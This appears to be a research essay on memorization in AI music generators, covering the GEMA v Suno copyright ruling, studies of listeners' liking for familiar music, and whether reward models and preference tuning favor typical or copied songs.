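GEMA entered the prompt for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" 176 times. The first copy may have appeared before the 176th attempt, and there may have been more than one. GEMA told the court that it had obtained other infringing tracks and had submitted the most striking example for each song. Suno disputed this, and GEMA never submitted the other tracks for these six songs.

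If the court judged the six tracks correctly, at least one of about 352 tracks copied "Atemlos durch die Nacht" (0.3%), and at least one of about eight copied "Mambo No. 5" (12.5%). The true shares could be much higher.

The court held that repeating a prompt does not steer the model, since every attempt starts from the same input and the same parameters. That is correct, so the number of attempts does little to weaken the finding of memorization. A model that had not stored the melody would be extremely unlikely to produce all of it even in 352 tries. But repetition does make a rare event easier to find. A song that appeared in 1% of tracks would turn up at least once in about 97% of batches of 352 tracks, but in only 8% of batches of eight.

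McBrearty asked why a model that had memorized a song would need 176 attempts, or even four, to reproduce it. A model can need many attempts because it draws at random from many possible continuations, and the memorized one may have a low probability.

The choice of songs limits these results more than the number of attempts does. GEMA entered another 3,441 prompts unrelated to these six songs. According to McBrearty, GEMA's website shows transcriptions for nine songs, three of which it left out of the lawsuit. If GEMA tried many songs and sued over those that Suno reproduced most clearly, "Mambo No. 5" may have needed only four prompts because it was unusually easy to reproduce. All six are also national or international hits, which a training set is likely to contain in many versions. The results therefore cannot be extended to an average song in Suno's training data.

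The outputs also do not show how often copying occurs in ordinary use, because every prompt contained the original lyrics. Suno said that its customers do not normally enter the words of existing songs, while GEMA cited forum and social media posts as evidence that many do. Suno also said that it now blocks protected lyrics, but GEMA replied that no such protection existed when it sued.

The court itself made a broader claim about harm to the market. According to PPC Land, it reasoned that because Suno had 2.21 million visitors in one month of 2024, the effect would be significant even if only one in 176 prompts produced a similar piece. That would follow if visitors generally prompted Suno as GEMA did, but there could be far fewer copies if nearly all of them wrote their own lyrics or just asked for a cheerful pop song.

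GEMA also claimed that Suno had infringed the right to make the songs available to the public, which applies only when people can get a work at a time of their choosing. Munich Regional Court I rejected this claim because a user who might need up to 176 attempts to get a song does not have that kind of access. GEMA won instead on a broader right of communication to the public.

### What the court ordered

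The court ordered Suno to stop using the six works for training in the United States. In Germany, Suno must stop storing the works in its models and stop offering models that contain them. The court also banned the six disputed outputs. Suno must disclose its related revenue and pay damages for four of the works, in an amount still to be set.

The court ruled on training in the United States under American law, including fair use, which permits some copying without a license. It acknowledged that two US judges had recently accepted a fair-use defense for training language models, in cases against Anthropic and Meta. It distinguished those cases because no one had shown that the models' outputs closely reproduced the books they were trained on, whereas six songs were recognizable in the outputs in this case. The evidence of copying therefore affected the rulings on both training and outputs.

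The judgment is not final. In a statement in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*, Suno said it was considering an appeal and that the court had misunderstood its technology. Suno had apparently not announced an appeal by early December 2026. In its summary, *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the law firm Morrison Foerster expects any appeal to focus on the finding that the prompts were simple and that repeating them did not steer the output.

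### The American cases

In June 2024, the major record labels sued Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York. Their complaints included outputs that they said closely resembled famous recordings. The labels prompted Suno with lyrics from Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode" and a description of 1950s rock and roll, and said the result reproduced the rhythm and melodic shape of the chorus. They prompted Udio with hints at the Temptations' "My Girl", including its year, its co-writer Smokey Robinson and the nickname of Motown's studio, and said listeners would recognize the result.

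The labels offered these examples as evidence that the companies had trained on their recordings. They did not claim that the outputs themselves infringed those recordings, a claim that section 114(b) would have made difficult. The examples are therefore only allegations of likeness, and the case may end without a ruling on their accuracy.

The labels' complaint against Suno also discusses producer tags, the short spoken or sung signatures that some producers put in their tracks. A tag is an arbitrary phrase, so a generator is very unlikely to invent the right one by following the conventions of a genre. If a tag appeared in an output, it would be good evidence that the model had stored something from its training recordings. It would not show that the model had stored a whole song, because the same tag can occur in dozens of tracks, much like the tone that Epple and colleagues planted in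 thousands of clips.

The labels filed an amended complaint in August 2026, and Suno answered it on September 1. Suno (2026) admits that it trained on tens of millions of recordings and that it took audio from YouTube, but denies that any similarity between its outputs and the labels' recordings proves what it trained on. It denies most of the specific examples on the basis that it lacks enough information to respond. This is a standard legal denial and is little evidence about the model. In its first answer, in 2024, Suno had already conceded that its training set presumably included recordings that the labels own.

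Suno's main defense is fair use. It describes the copying in training as a process hidden from the public that leads to a new, non-infringing product. This defense is more persuasive if the product really is new, so evidence of regurgitation could matter even though the labels are not suing over outputs. The Munich court used this reasoning, but its view of fair use does not bind American judges.

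Several of the original opponents have since made deals with the generator companies. According to *GEMA v Suno*, a summary by the law firm Bristows, Warner settled with Suno and licensed its music to the company in November 2025, and Universal has made a licensing deal with Udio. Universal and Sony were still suing Suno in September 2026. The settlements ended those disputes before a court decided whether the generators had copied anything, so they are not evidence either way.

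When Suno and Warner announced their deal, Suno said it would introduce models trained on licensed music in 2026 and retire its existing ones. Licensing changes who gets paid and what is legal, but it does not stop a model from memorizing songs. A smaller licensed catalog could make memorization more likely if developers repeat each recording more often during training. Bristows reports that GEMA now offers a licensed training set of about 178,000 sound files, far fewer than the tens of millions of recordings that Suno used.

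### Evidence about preference tuning

The court cases provide almost no information about whether Suno's tuning affected the copying. The Munich court's statement of facts describes how Suno turned recordings into tokens and adjusted the model's parameters over many training cycles, but it mentions no stage in which listeners' choices changed the finished model. In the American case, Suno admits only that its training includes "additional further technical refinements". This could mean preference tuning, but it could just as well mean improvements to audio quality or a safety measure.

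Suno's website returns two tracks per prompt, the same arrangement Cideron and colleagues used to collect listeners' choices for MusicRL. A company could tune a model using data on which track people play, keep or share. The court documents do not establish that Suno did so for the versions GEMA tested.

Comparing those two versions would not solve the problem. Suno released version 3.5 in May 2024 and version 4 that November, and the judgment gives only combined prompt counts for them. Even with separate counts, the versions may have differed in training data, size and architecture as well as in any tuning. A useful comparison would test the same model immediately before and after preference tuning, with identical prompts and settings.

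Such a comparison would also need far more tracks than GEMA generated. If a model reproduced a song in one of every 352 tracks before tuning and two of every 352 afterward, a researcher would need roughly 8,000 tracks from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Suno could run that test if it has kept the untuned versions of its models, but GEMA could not because it has access only to the public website.

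## Do listeners prefer music that sounds familiar?

Listeners usually prefer familiar music, but only part of that preference would favor copies. People tend to like a piece more after hearing it a few times, so a copy of a well-known song could have an advantage. They also like styles they already know and melodies they can partly predict, but a new song can offer these just as well as a copy can. People can also tire of a piece, and very predictable music tends to bore them. Researchers have hardly studied how listeners react when they recognize a tune in AI-generated music.

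### Knowing the piece, knowing the style and predicting the next note

Suppose the seven-note hook of "Tin Lanterns" ends on a note that few ballads would use. Someone who has owned the record for years expects that note, but someone who knows many ballads and has never heard this one expects a more ordinary ending and is surprised. *Atonal Music*, an article on how people come to enjoy music without a key, calls expectations about a particular piece "veridical" and expectations drawn from a style "schematic".

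Researchers can measure how predictable a note is by training a model on existing music and checking what probability it gives that note. If the probability is $p$, the note's surprise in bits is

$$\text{surprise} = -\log_2 p$$

A note with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/16 has 4 bits. Uncertainty is the entropy of the possible next notes, which is the average surprise expected before the note arrives. The surprises of a melody's notes add up to $-\log_2$ of the probability of the whole melody, so a melody with little surprise per note is typical.

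Training a token-based generator lowers the same measure of surprise on its training recordings, calculated over audio tokens instead of notes. The generator therefore assigns high probability to a recording it has memorized, even if the recording's hook still surprises people. So listeners who prefer predictable music won't necessarily prefer what the generator has memorized.

### Hearing a piece again

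In 1968, the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that people come to like things simply by encountering them. He told participants that they were learning difficult words, presented invented words up to 25 times each, and then asked them to rate how "good" the words were. The more often a word had appeared, the better people rated it. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect.

People can prefer something they have encountered before without consciously remembering it. *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure* (Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner, 2004) describes a 1980 experiment in which Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc showed people polygons five times each, for a thousandth of a second each time. When people later saw an old polygon beside a new one, they preferred the old one 60% of the time but identified it as the more familiar one only 48% of the time, no better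 than guessing.

Peretz, Gaudreau and Bonnel (1998), in *Exposure Effects on Music Preference and Recognition*, found a similar split between liking and memory for melodies. Participants listened to familiar and unfamiliar melodies, then heard them again mixed with others. Half rated how much they liked each melody, and half tried to pick out the ones they had heard earlier. Hearing the unfamiliar melodies earlier made participants like them more. Changing the instrument's sound between hearings made recognition much worse but barely affected liking. If the same is true of full songs, "Tin Lanterns" played on guitars could appeal to people partly because they have heard the original, even if they don't recognize the tune.

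Szpunar and colleagues tested how liking changes with the number of hearings. They played 40 students 15-second excerpts from recordings of orchestral and chamber music by composers such as Bach, Mozart and Tchaikovsky. Each student heard six excerpts, two of them twice, two 8 times and two 32 times. Half of the students had to name the lead instrument each time, which made them listen closely. The others heard the music quietly in one ear while they followed an audiobook in the other. All the students then rated how much they liked the six excerpts and six new ones on a scale from 1 to 7.

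Among the close listeners, average liking rose to 4.65 after 8 hearings and then fell. After 32 hearings, they liked the excerpts no more than music they had never heard. Among the students following the audiobook, liking was still rising at 32 hearings. The same team found a weaker rise and fall when close listeners heard seven-note sequences, and no change when they heard piano tones that fit no ordinary scale. Students who heard those piano tones in the background came to like them slightly more, although they barely remembered them.

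Researchers disagree about whether boredom sets in at all. In *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, Madison and Schiölde (2017) gave 15 adults CDs of 40 unfamiliar instrumental excerpts, mostly in popular styles. The participants played the excerpts once a day for about four weeks, usually while doing chores, eating or driving. Liking rose steadily over 28 hearings for both simple and complex music. Four participants' liking declined slightly toward the end, but none of these declines was statistically significant.

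By contrast, *Predictability and Uncertainty in the Pleasure of Music* (Gold, Pearce and colleagues, 2019) found that 27 people liked the same music less over seven hearings.

Differences in attention and in the spacing of repetitions probably explain much of the disagreement. The students who named instruments concentrated on the same few excerpts repeatedly in a session of about 40 minutes, and few people listen to music that way. Madison and Schiölde's participants heard each excerpt once a day while partly occupied with something else. But this study had no comparison excerpts that people heard only at the end, so some of the rise may reflect growing goodwill toward the whole collection. Participants had also agreed to listen to 40 minutes of unfamiliar music a day, which suggests they were more patient than most listeners.

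The benefit of repetition does not seem to depend on culture. According to PsyPost's *Psychological and neurobiological foundations of musical pleasure illuminated by new research*, Chinese and American listeners responded similarly to repeated melodies when the musical material was new to both groups.

### Familiar styles and familiar choices

In Madison and Schiölde's experiment, listening to similar music predicted liking better than the number of hearings did. At the first session, participants rated how far they agreed with the statement "I listen to similar music". This rating had a standardized weight of 0.551, meaning that liking was expected to rise by 0.551 standard deviations when the rating rose by one standard deviation. The weights were 0.464 for the number of hearings and 0.226 for complexity.

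Madison and Schiölde conclude that familiarity is the most important single factor in liking. The evidence that familiarity with a style increases liking is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because people mostly listen to music they already like. Someone who loves bossa nova will report listening to similar music and will rate a new bossa nova track highly, even if the listening did nothing to create the taste. The experimenters controlled how many times people heard the music in the study, but not what they had listened to beforehand.

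*The same old song* (Ward, Goodman and Irwin, 2014) found that people say they would prefer unfamiliar music but then choose familiar songs, playlists and radio stations. According to CTV News' *You may not like new music as much as you think*, many participants had given up on radio because it played so little new music, yet they picked old tracks from their past when offered a pair of songs. Familiarity predicted choices at least as well as liking did. People were also more likely to choose songs they were sick of, presumably because they knew them well.

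Ward and colleagues attribute the pattern to a low need for stimulation from music. In one test, people with a more demanding mental task chose stations with familiar music even more often. This may not mean that tired or distracted raters would favor familiar clips too, because the participants were choosing what to listen to, not judging which of two new clips is better. Old favorites also come with memories that unfamiliar songs lack.

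### How much surprise people enjoy

Around 1970, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that people prefer moderately stimulating things. Music that is too simple or familiar bores them, and music that is too complex or strange puts them off, so a graph of liking against complexity or unfamiliarity forms an inverted U. In *Emptying Rooms*, Chmiel and Schubert (2017) call this a simple and well-supported explanation of musical preference, but they study extreme music, which it may not explain.

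Gold and colleagues tested the idea by calculating the music's surprise and uncertainty instead of relying on impressions of complexity. Listeners in two groups, of 43 and 27 people, most liked music with intermediate levels of both. When the next note was hard to guess, they more strongly preferred a predictable outcome. *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies*, a later paper by the same researchers, again found that this kind of complexity affects liking.

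Ratings fell over the seven repetitions in Gold and colleagues' experiment, but listeners still preferred music of intermediate complexity. By the seventh hearing, they presumably knew roughly what was coming. A departure from the usual style can apparently keep some of its appeal even when listeners expect it, so the odd last note of "Tin Lanterns" need not become dull to someone who knows the song.

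For *Uncertainty and Surprise Jointly Predict Musical Pleasure* (2019), Vincent Cheung and colleagues trained a model on 80,000 chords from 745 American chart hits. They then played people chord progressions from the songs, without the melodies or lyrics so that the songs could not be recognized (Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, *The Science of a Billboard Hit Song*, 2019). Listeners enjoyed a surprising chord when they had felt sure of what was coming, and an unsurprising chord when they had been unsure. They got less pleasure when uncertainty and surprise were both low or both high.

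These experiments do not show that people like surprise in general. In a follow-up, *Cognitive and sensory expectations independently shape musical expectancy and pleasure*, Cheung and colleagues separated two reasons a chord might be surprising. It could be improbable given the harmonic patterns people learn from other music, or it could contrast in sound with the chords just before it. At an average level of uncertainty, improbable chords were less pleasant (standardized weight −0.314), while contrasting sounds were more pleasant (0.188). Listeners seem to like predictable harmony with some variety in the sound.

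Such a preference could even move a generator's output away from the song it is copying. For example, McBrearty noticed that Suno's version of "Daddy Cool" has a more expected chord than the original. A listener who did not know the song might find that chord slightly more pleasant. Tuning toward such judgments would smooth out the unusual details that distinguish a song from others in its style.

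Popular songs also seem to benefit from being a little unusual. Among 25,102 songs that reached the US Billboard Hot 100 between 1958 and 2016, the most successful tended to be somewhat unlike the songs that had charted in the previous year. Both very typical and very unusual songs did worse. Sociologists call this pattern optimal differentiation. The effect on time in the charts was small. A song one standard deviation less typical than average stayed for about 11.5 weeks instead of 11. The data exclude songs that never charted, so they provide little evidence of how original a song can be before most listeners reject it.

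Optimal differentiation does not necessarily protect against copying. The similarity measure uses eleven features, such as tempo and danceability, but does not compare melodies, and it compares a song only with recent hits. A faithful remake of a 1980s song could therefore count as optimally different from current music even though it is entirely derivative.

### When someone recognizes the tune

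The mere-exposure experiments suggest that people could like a copied tune more if they have heard the original, but recognizing it might cancel that effect. One theory is that people process familiar things more easily and mistake that ease for quality. If they remember hearing the tune before, they can attribute the ease to the earlier hearing and discount it. If so, a re-sung "Tin Lanterns" would appeal most to people who had heard the original on a shop radio and forgotten it.

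The musical evidence only partly fits this theory. In Szpunar and colleagues' orchestral experiment, the students following the audiobook got better at recognizing the excerpts they heard more often and liked those excerpts more. *Listen, Learn, Like!*, a brain-imaging study, likewise found that participants preferred the melodies they had heard most often and recognized them better. People can therefore recognize a melody and still like it more for having heard it. But those participants had no reason to object to the repetition, because nobody had presented the melodies as new.

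A listener who recognizes a copied song may also care about who wrote it. Recognition alone doesn't spoil music, since audiences enjoy cover bands, but those audiences know the band is playing other people's songs. A user who asks a generator for a new song and hears "Forever Young" might enjoy it, worry about copyright or conclude that the generator has failed. Someone who entered the lyrics hoping to get "Forever Young" would probably be pleased. Whether the output wins a comparison could therefore depend on what the user wanted.

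Some indirect evidence suggests that beliefs about a song's origin affect enjoyment. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a short review, reports that in several studies listeners liked music less or rated its quality lower when they believed AI had made it, although the effect varied with the genre and the experiment. A possible reason, described in *Moral echoes*, is that people respond to music partly as they would to a person, by imagining the composer's feelings and intentions. If so, learning that a tune is stolen could also reduce their enjoyment. However, people may object to AI authorship for reasons unrelated to copying.

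Recent studies of generated music address related questions but don't answer this one. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) asked 178 people how familiar they found instrumental excerpts from Suno and Stable Audio, and how much they liked them. People who rated an excerpt's familiarity 4 or 5 out of 5 also had to say whether they associated it with a particular person or experience. Because the excerpts were newly generated, a high familiarity rating could mean either that the listener had noticed a copy or that the music was conventional. The study probably contained no copies, since it used only 76 excerpts, all generated from general descriptions of style and mood. Its main finding was that people's attitudes toward AI best predicted how much they liked the music.

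In *Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media*, participants watched 14 short videos with either film music by human composers or soundtracks made with Stable Audio in 2024. They rated the human music as more familiar, at 3.31 out of 5 compared with 3.13 and 3.00 for two sets of generated soundtracks, but their ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant they felt did not differ significantly. This is only weak evidence against a strong preference for familiar music, because the videos also affected how people felt and nobody rated how much they liked the soundtracks.

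Research on musical plagiarism often deliberately uses music that listeners won't recognize. *Understanding Human Perception of Music Plagiarism Through a Computational Approach* (2026) proposes to have listeners judge the similarity of 15 pairs of piano tracks, using newly made music so that prior knowledge does not bias the answers. This is a sensible way to study similarity, but it cannot measure how people react to a copy of a hit they know. To measure that, researchers could play people re-sung hits alongside new songs of equal quality, tell some of them that all the music should be original, and record both liking and recognition.

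### Choosing between two short clips

In comparisons like MusicRL's, both clips are newly generated, so a user can have heard a clip before only if it copies an existing piece. If 1 clip in 1,000 is a copy, near the top of the range found with ordinary text prompts, about 1 pair in 500 contains one. If every listener had heard the original and picked the copy 60% of the time, as people did with the polygons, familiarity with the piece would change about 1 choice in 5,000.

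A copy's advantage within its own pair would be larger. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of about 0.4. However, the 60% figure was measured with shapes, and a famous hook could do much better, or much worse if listeners object to the copying. Listeners also might not recognize a song they have heard before, so asking whether they knew either clip could miss some effects of earlier listening.

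Familiarity with the style should matter less, because both clips follow the same prompt. A user who loves slow ballads will find the style of both equally familiar, so the choice is more likely to depend on which clip is the more convincing ballad.

Whether listeners prefer the more predictable of two clips depends on the clips. They should prefer the more typical one when the other has a wandering melody or a chord that sounds like a mistake. If both are competent but dull, the inverted U suggests that listeners could prefer the less typical one. Typicality bias, a tendency to prefer the more typical of two equally good outputs, would therefore be easier to explain when a generator still makes musical mistakes than when its songs are already very conventional.

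Most of the experiments on surprise had people rate pieces individually, and *Context changes judgments of liking and predictability for melodies* points out that researchers know less about how people judge pieces relative to each other. Small differences may matter more in a direct comparison. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025) found that listeners could not tell AI songs from human ones in random pairs but could when the two songs were very similar. Two clips from one prompt are often similar too, so a single odd note or a smeared vocal may decide which clip a listener picks.

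A single comparison also ends before boredom is likely to set in. In the study by Szpunar and colleagues, people who listened closely still liked the orchestral excerpts more after 8 hearings than before the first, and their liking dropped only somewhere between 8 and 32 hearings. A user who hears each clip once can reward a catchy, predictable chorus without finding out whether it becomes tiresome.

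## What do listener ratings teach a reward model about familiar music?

A reward model trained on listener ratings learns more than whether a clip matches its prompt and sounds clean. It could also learn a preference for familiar music, but the main studies of music reward models did not measure this. The clearest evidence of a related bias comes from written text, where raters tend to favor the more predictable of two equally correct answers. In music, a similar bias would favor conventional songs at least as much as copies of existing ones.

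### What 300,000 choices contained

Cideron and colleagues trained the reward model on 285,000 of MusicRL's 300,000 pairs and set aside the other 15,000 for testing. In 60% of the test pairs, the model gave the higher score to the clip the user had chosen, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Part of the reason for this low figure is that listeners disagree. When the team judged 156 of the pairs themselves, they matched the users' choices only 60% of the time. For comparison, people judging text summaries agree 73% to 77% of the time. But a model can do better than one listener predicting another, because it can learn what most people like. Suppose that each listener picks the more popular clip with probability $q$. Two listeners then agree with probability

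$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

which is 0.6 when $q$ is about 0.72. A model that always identified the more popular clip would therefore be right about 72% of the time, or less if some pairs divide listeners more evenly than others. By this estimate, MusicRL's reward model learned nearly half of what it could have learned, although 156 pairs are too few for a precise figure.

The team then tried simpler ways of guessing the users' choices.

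| Way of guessing which clip the user chose | Correct |
|---|---:|
| The clip that better matches the prompt, by an automatic score | 51.6% |
| The clip with better audio quality, by an automatic score | 53.3% |
| A reward model that hears only 3 to 5 seconds | 56% |
| The full reward model | 60% |

Removing the prompt from the input barely changed the reward model's accuracy. Cideron and colleagues conclude that users responded to musical qualities beyond audio quality and how well the music matched the prompt.

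That is probably right, but those qualities matter more than the two low percentages suggest. Both clips in a pair came from the same model and the same prompt, so they often matched the prompt about equally well and had similar sound. A quality that hardly differs between two clips cannot explain many choices, even if listeners care about it a lot. When the team tuned MusicLM on the automatic scores for prompt match and audio quality, without any user choices, raters preferred the result to the original in 83% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. The figure for tuning on users' choices was 74%.

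The users' reward also seems to reflect audio quality to a good degree. Tuning on this reward raised the automatic quality score from 3.5 to 4 out of 5, while the score for prompt match fell slightly.

### Where familiarity could come in

The users had no instructions, so they could have chosen a clip because it reminded them of a song they knew. The experiment with shorter clips is also consistent with this. A few seconds are enough to hear a smeared vocal or a muffled piano, but the reward model was more accurate with longer clips. The extra seconds might have contained a familiar hook, or they might have contained a wandering melody, a clumsy transition or a good chorus that nobody had heard before.

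The team also had to start the reward model from MusicLM's own weights, because one trained from scratch did no better than chance. MusicLM had learned to predict the next token in millions of recordings, so its weights held information about which sounds usually follow which, and may also have held some particular songs. A reward model built on those weights could learn to score a clip higher because it is typical, or because MusicLM has memorized it.

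But the same weights would help with almost any musical judgment. They help a model distinguish a guitar from a synthesizer and a steady beat from an unsteady one, which is hard to learn from 285,000 noisy choices. The failure of training from scratch shows that the reward model needed prior knowledge of music, but it doesn't show which part of that knowledge the model used.

The reward model could have learned a preference for typical music much more easily than a preference for songs that listeners recognize. In nearly every pair, one clip is at least slightly more typical than the other, so all 300,000 choices could contain information about whether users prefer typical music. Copies are far rarer. If 1 clip in 1,000 was a copy, about 600 pairs contained one. If users chose the copy 60% of the time, they would have picked it in 360 of those pairs and rejected it in 240, a difference of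 only 120 choices spread over many different songs. To learn from so few examples, the reward model would need some feature that the copies had in common, such as the high probability that a generator assigns to music it has memorized.

Cideron and colleagues did not ask users whether a clip sounded familiar, compare users' choices with the clips' probabilities under MusicLM, or check the pairs for copies. Their results are therefore compatible with users strongly preferring familiar music, disliking it, or having no preference.

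### What developers use now

Suno trained version 6 of its model, released on September 9, 2026, on licensed recordings and user data, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026). The company says the user data consists of "signals" about which of the two versions of a song a user preferred, not audio that people uploaded, and that it uses these signals to learn what people are likely to enjoy. Chief product officer Jack Brody listed "how we tune them based on preferences" among the reasons the new models had improved.

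Brody also told Axios that v6 draws on what Suno learned about preferences from earlier models (*Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*). The Munich court found that two of those models could reproduce well-known songs, so some of the choices behind v6 may have been between a recognizable copy and a weaker attempt. A user who entered a song's lyrics hoping to hear that song would presumably have chosen the copy.

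Suno's account leaves out details that determine how much this matters, including what counts as a signal and how the preferences enter training. A reward model would pass on only general tendencies from the old choices. DPO would train v6 on the preferred versions, so a copy generated by an earlier model could become training material. Brody says v6's data includes nothing from Universal or Sony, but v6 could still learn one of their songs this way.

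Suno also offers v6-wild, a model it describes as "less predictable and more varied." Evidently some customers find the main model too predictable. It is unclear from the description whether preference tuning made the main model predictable.

Other developers ask people about particular qualities instead of overall taste. *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes collecting human choices about musicality, lyric accuracy and prompt alignment for Alibaba's song generator, and training a reward model for each. This makes the lyric and prompt scores easier to interpret. Familiarity could still affect the musicality score, since raters may find a melody more musical partly because it resembles one they know.

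Many developers don't collect new listener choices. *DiffRhythm+* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used automatic judges to score each batch of generated songs, then treated the best and worst as a preferred and rejected pair if their scores were far enough apart. SongEval, which was trained on professional musicians' ratings, scored songs with vocals, and Audiobox Aesthetics, a general judge of audio, scored instrumentals. SongEval's memorability criterion could reward copies, but it could also reward a memorable new chorus, and professional musicians may be more likely than other listeners to notice a borrowed tune and mark it down.

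Automatic judges can also differ on how much better one generator is than another. Alibaba's team doubted that SongEval, trained on about 2,000 songs, would work well on music unlike those songs. They trained their own musicality judge on 80,000 songs that people had rated, with melody counting for 40% of the score. It scored WanSong at 5.49 out of 10 and Suno's version 5 at 4.18. On SongEval's musicality scale, the two were nearly tied, at 4.55 and 4.56 out of 5. So what a generator learns from a musicality score depends a good deal on whose ratings trained the judge.

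### What the automatic judges can hear

A reward model can favor a particular song only if it can distinguish that song from others in the same style. TuneJury probably can't do this well. It was trained on 17,554 pairs, and it scores each clip by combining descriptions of the sound from two existing networks, CLAP and MERT. Kim and colleagues, who built TuneJury, average the MERT description over the whole clip, which they acknowledge loses variation within a song.

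A melody depends on the order of its notes, and averaging removes much of the information about order. CLAP also helps little, since it flagged only one of the 32 confirmed copies in the MixAudio audit. TuneJury could therefore reward the breathy voice and muffled piano of "Tin Lanterns", but it would be poor at distinguishing the song's hook from another melody sung the same way. MusicRL's reward model processes the audio tokens in order, so it is better able to recognize a tune.

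Despite this limitation, TuneJury chose the clip that people preferred in 70.9% of 2,035 test pairs. MusicRL's figure was lower, at 60%, but many of TuneJury's pairs were easier because the clips came from different generators or had clearly different ratings. On a separate set of votes from Music Arena, a public website for comparing generators, TuneJury was right 71.9% of the time, compared with 73.9% for SongEval and 67.4% for Audiobox Aesthetics. Two members of the TuneJury team judged 30 of those pairs and matched the public's vote on 19 and 21 of them. Automatic judges can apparently predict the public's choices about as well as another person can, even if they are barely sensitive to the tune.

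Reward models may predict listener preferences partly by recognizing the generator. On votes from February and March 2026, after TuneJury's training data ended, its agreement with users fell to about 54%. Adding a fixed correction for each generator, estimated from about 100 new votes, recovered around 5 points. TuneJury had apparently learned to associate the sound of particular generators with good or bad music, and new generators did not fit the pattern.

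Something similar happens with text. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same reward model on 25 different selections of users' choices between chatbot answers. They compared its accuracy on each pair when that pair was in the training data and when it was not. In one of their two datasets, which chatbots wrote the answers affected accuracy more than any other feature they measured. The reward models also relied too heavily on simple cues such as length and whether the answer complied with the request.

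Such shortcuts could give copies an advantage unrelated to familiarity. If a reward model associates good music with professional mixing, it may score a near-identical copy of a studio recording highly because of its mix. It would score a new song with the same production just as highly.

### Do the judges prefer human recordings?

Reward models often score generated clips above existing recordings, which suggests they don't simply measure how closely a clip resembles those recordings. Kim and colleagues had TuneJury score 100 clips from each of four generators and 100 clips of human music. People had rated the human music highest for musicality, but TuneJury ranked it third, below two versions of MusicGen.

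The TuneJury team attributes this to a lack of relevant training data. Only one of the four datasets compared human recordings with generated music, and crowdworkers preferred the human recordings in just 59% of those comparisons. The other three compared only AI clips with each other, so the training data provided little information about how TuneJury should score human music.

The two scoring models used to develop DiffRhythm+ rank its songs differently against human ones. SongEval scored human songs above those of every generator tested on all five of its criteria, including memorability, where human songs scored 4.05 out of 5 and DiffRhythm+ scored about 3.7. Audiobox Aesthetics scored DiffRhythm+ higher than human songs for enjoyment, at 7.35 to 7.44 compared with 7.16. The developers had used both models to filter training data and choose preference pairs, which may have inflated their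 generator's scores.

These comparisons are evidence against a general preference for real recordings, but weak evidence about copies. They average over many human recordings without separating famous songs from obscure ones, or songs a generator has memorized from those it has not. A judge could rate human music below MusicGen on average and still give a high score to "Forever Young".

### A reward that measures how typical the sound is

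Most music rewards favor typical music only indirectly, if at all, through a score for something else. In *MR-FlowDPO*, Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward that measures typicality more directly. Their generator's rhythm often drifted, and they wanted to favor clips that sounded coherent.

They began by training HuBERT, a network that learns by predicting hidden stretches of audio, on the same 20,000 hours of music as the generator. They then sorted the network's descriptions of short moments of sound into 1,024 categories. To score a clip, they calculate how well each moment fits each category, convert the results into probabilities, and keep the highest. The reward is the average of the logarithms:

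$$\text{reward} = \frac{\log m_1 + \log m_2 + \dots + \log m_T}{T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of moments in the clip, and $m_1$ to $m_T$ are the highest category probability at each moment. A moment contributes −0.11 if its highest probability is 0.9 and −1.39 if it is 0.25. Clips made of easily classified sounds therefore score higher.

Ziv and colleagues interpret the reward as the likelihood of a sequence of musical sounds. This likelihood is only loosely related to psychologists' measures of surprise, because the network has already processed each moment when it assigns that moment's probabilities. It measures how well the sounds fit the usual categories of the training music, and a melody could take an unexpected turn using ordinary sounds.

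Rewarding typicality can also go wrong. Silence and noise often received high scores, so the team had to discard clips that scored above a maximum. Within that limit, the new reward made the tempo steadier, as the team wanted. Estimates of the tempo within a clip varied by 8.06 beats per minute with rewards for prompt match and production quality alone, and by 6.00 with the new reward added.

A copy of "Tin Lanterns" would probably do well under this reward, since HuBERT learned from the same recordings as the generator, but so would many new songs made of similar sounds. One song among 20,000 hours barely affects the boundaries between the 1,024 categories, so the reward should favor common material much more than any single recording. After tuning, the generator's output as a whole was further from a set of held-out human tracks, with the distance rising from 0.78 to 1.76 on a standard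 measure. None of the reported measures compares an output with individual training songs.

### Typicality bias in written text

The best-known evidence that raters favor typical material comes from language models. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters systematically prefer familiar text, citing research on mere exposure and on how people respond to things that are easy to process. They model the reward for an answer as

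$$\text{reward} = \text{usefulness} + \alpha \log p + \text{noise}$$

where usefulness is how good the answer really is, and $p$ is the probability that a language model without preference tuning would give that answer to the same prompt. The number $\alpha$ measures typicality bias, and a value of zero would mean that raters are indifferent to how typical an answer is.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates $\alpha$ using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It uses 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings to test whether the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 when the language model Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did. Both estimates have a margin of 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

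The test used the average log-probability per token. If these are natural logarithms, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 means that an answer scoring one unit, or nat, higher should win about 64% of comparisons with an equally correct one. A nat per token is a large difference. Short stories on the same prompt differed by a more ordinary 0.3 to 0.45 nats, and for gaps of that size the two estimates predict that the more typical text would win about 54% to 57% of the time.

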